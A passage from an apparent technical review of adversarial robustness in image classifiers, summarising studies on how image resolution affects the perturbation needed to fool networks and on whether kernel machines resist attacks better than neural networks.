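Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a larger test of the effect of resolution. They used three image collections: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (artificial images from ten generators, where the classifier had to identify which generator made each image). They shrank the high-resolution originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so each collection showed the same scenes at every size. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without three defences, and used the same split between training and test images at every resolution.

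For each network, they found the mean squared change per colour value enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution, and the corresponding Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
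|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 6 to 23, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension grows. The total length of the perturbations rose, however, because a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values to change. The mean squared change is the better guide for comparison with the relative perturbation δ, because distances between images of the same scenes grow by a factor of about 6 between these two resolutions. Relative to those distances, the perturbations shrink.

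On ResynthDB, even the total length fell for some networks, from 0.29 to 0.16 for an undefended ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Telling image generators apart probably depends on faint traces that survive only at high resolution, and a small perturbation can disguise them.

One of the four architectures uses a frozen CLIP image encoder and first resizes every image to 224 pixels per side. Larger originals therefore give the attacker more values to adjust without changing the size of the encoder's input, which helps separate the two effects. Without a defence, the architecture's mean squared change on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the originals grew larger. Larger originals also preserved more detail, however, so the experiment does not isolate either cause.

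Shafahi and others proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class's probability is spread widely enough over the cube of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined whether real classes meet this condition, by enclosing each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. They expressed the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where n is the number of colour values. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for images 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96.

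The classes therefore occupy a minute part of the cube, and Shafahi's formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example. The measured volumes are rough, because calculating them required creating tens of thousands of altered copies per class, but they are far too small for the theorem to explain the experiments. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not estimate LID, and they leave open whether the fragility is caused by high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the design of neural networks.

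They also tested attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, which are closer to the 2016 attack on a chosen target. At 64 pixels, these needed a mean squared change 3.5 to 3.8 times as large as ordinary attacks did. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.3 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30 but rose to 3.9 on ResynthDB.

### Kernel machines

Kernel machines are closer to nearest-neighbour classifiers than neural networks are, because they predict from the similarity between an input and the stored examples. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write the score for each class as

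$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x,x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a stored example, $\alpha_i$ is a weight learned in training and K is the kernel, a measure of similarity. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The length scale σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it is very small, the nearest stored example dominates the sum, and the classifier behaves much like 1-NN.

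Yadav and colleagues varied the type of classifier but not the dimension of the data. They compared several kernel machines with fully connected and convolutional networks, mainly on three collections of 28-by-28-pixel images: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They ran the same two gradient-based attacks on every classifier and reported the lower of the two accuracies. On these collections, kernel machines generally kept more of their accuracy than ordinarily trained networks as the attacks grew stronger. The advantage reached 40 percentage points with all classes and 70 points with only two.

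The type of kernel machine also made a large difference. When an attacker could change each KMNIST pixel by up to 40/255, accuracy was as follows.

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | 12.5% |
| Convolutional network trained on adversarial examples | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network trained on adversarial examples | 20.1% |

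The three kernel machines used the same images and the same kind of kernel, so the LID of the data cannot explain the gap between 73.4 and 12.5 per cent. They differed in their loss functions and in settings such as σ, which the researchers tuned separately. The most robust machine also tended to be less accurate on unaltered images.

Yadav and colleagues also found that shorter length scales and less smooth kernels gave more robustness, so relying on the closest stored examples did not make these classifiers more fragile. But as with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a better attack might lower the measured robustness. When an input is many length scales from every stored example, all the class scores are close to zero and barely change, which could hinder an attack.

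To check for this, the researchers added an attack that needs no gradients, and found a problem only with an approximate version of one kernel. But this attack also relies on changes in the scores, so it could fail for the same reason. They acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, though they think this is unlikely. They offer no proof that kernel machines are more robust.

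The advantage is also less clear on more complex images. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points in four of five randomly chosen two-class tasks. The paper is inconsistent about whether kernel machines also beat the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

### Different dimensions and different scales

A direct test of the conjecture would vary LID while keeping the number of coordinates, the distance between classes and the type of classifier fixed. None of these experiments does this. Haldar and colleagues come closest when they raise ℓ in simulated data with 2,000 coordinates, but the classes also move apart as ℓ rises.

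In the simulation, inputs lie at a distance of about 1 from their cluster's centre, and the typical distance between centres is $\sqrt{2\ell}$, ignoring the shifts. Raising ℓ from 25 to 100 doubles the distance between centres from 7.1 to 14.1. This increases the robustness radius that the half-gap bound guarantees for a 1-NN classifier from roughly 2.9 to 6.4. But the δ given by the simple formula for climbing from rank 100 to rank 1 falls from 0.17 to 0.05. The neighbours therefore become easier to reorder while the label becomes harder to change, so a network that became more robust as ℓ rose would not contradict the 2016 theorem.

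The choice of scale can also change a conclusion. Suppose someone doubles the width and height of every image by replacing each pixel with four copies. LID and the relative perturbation that a 1-NN attack needs stay the same. All Euclidean distances double, so the classifier is twice as robust when its robustness radius is measured in Euclidean length, but only as robust as before when measured by mean squared change or maximum change per pixel.
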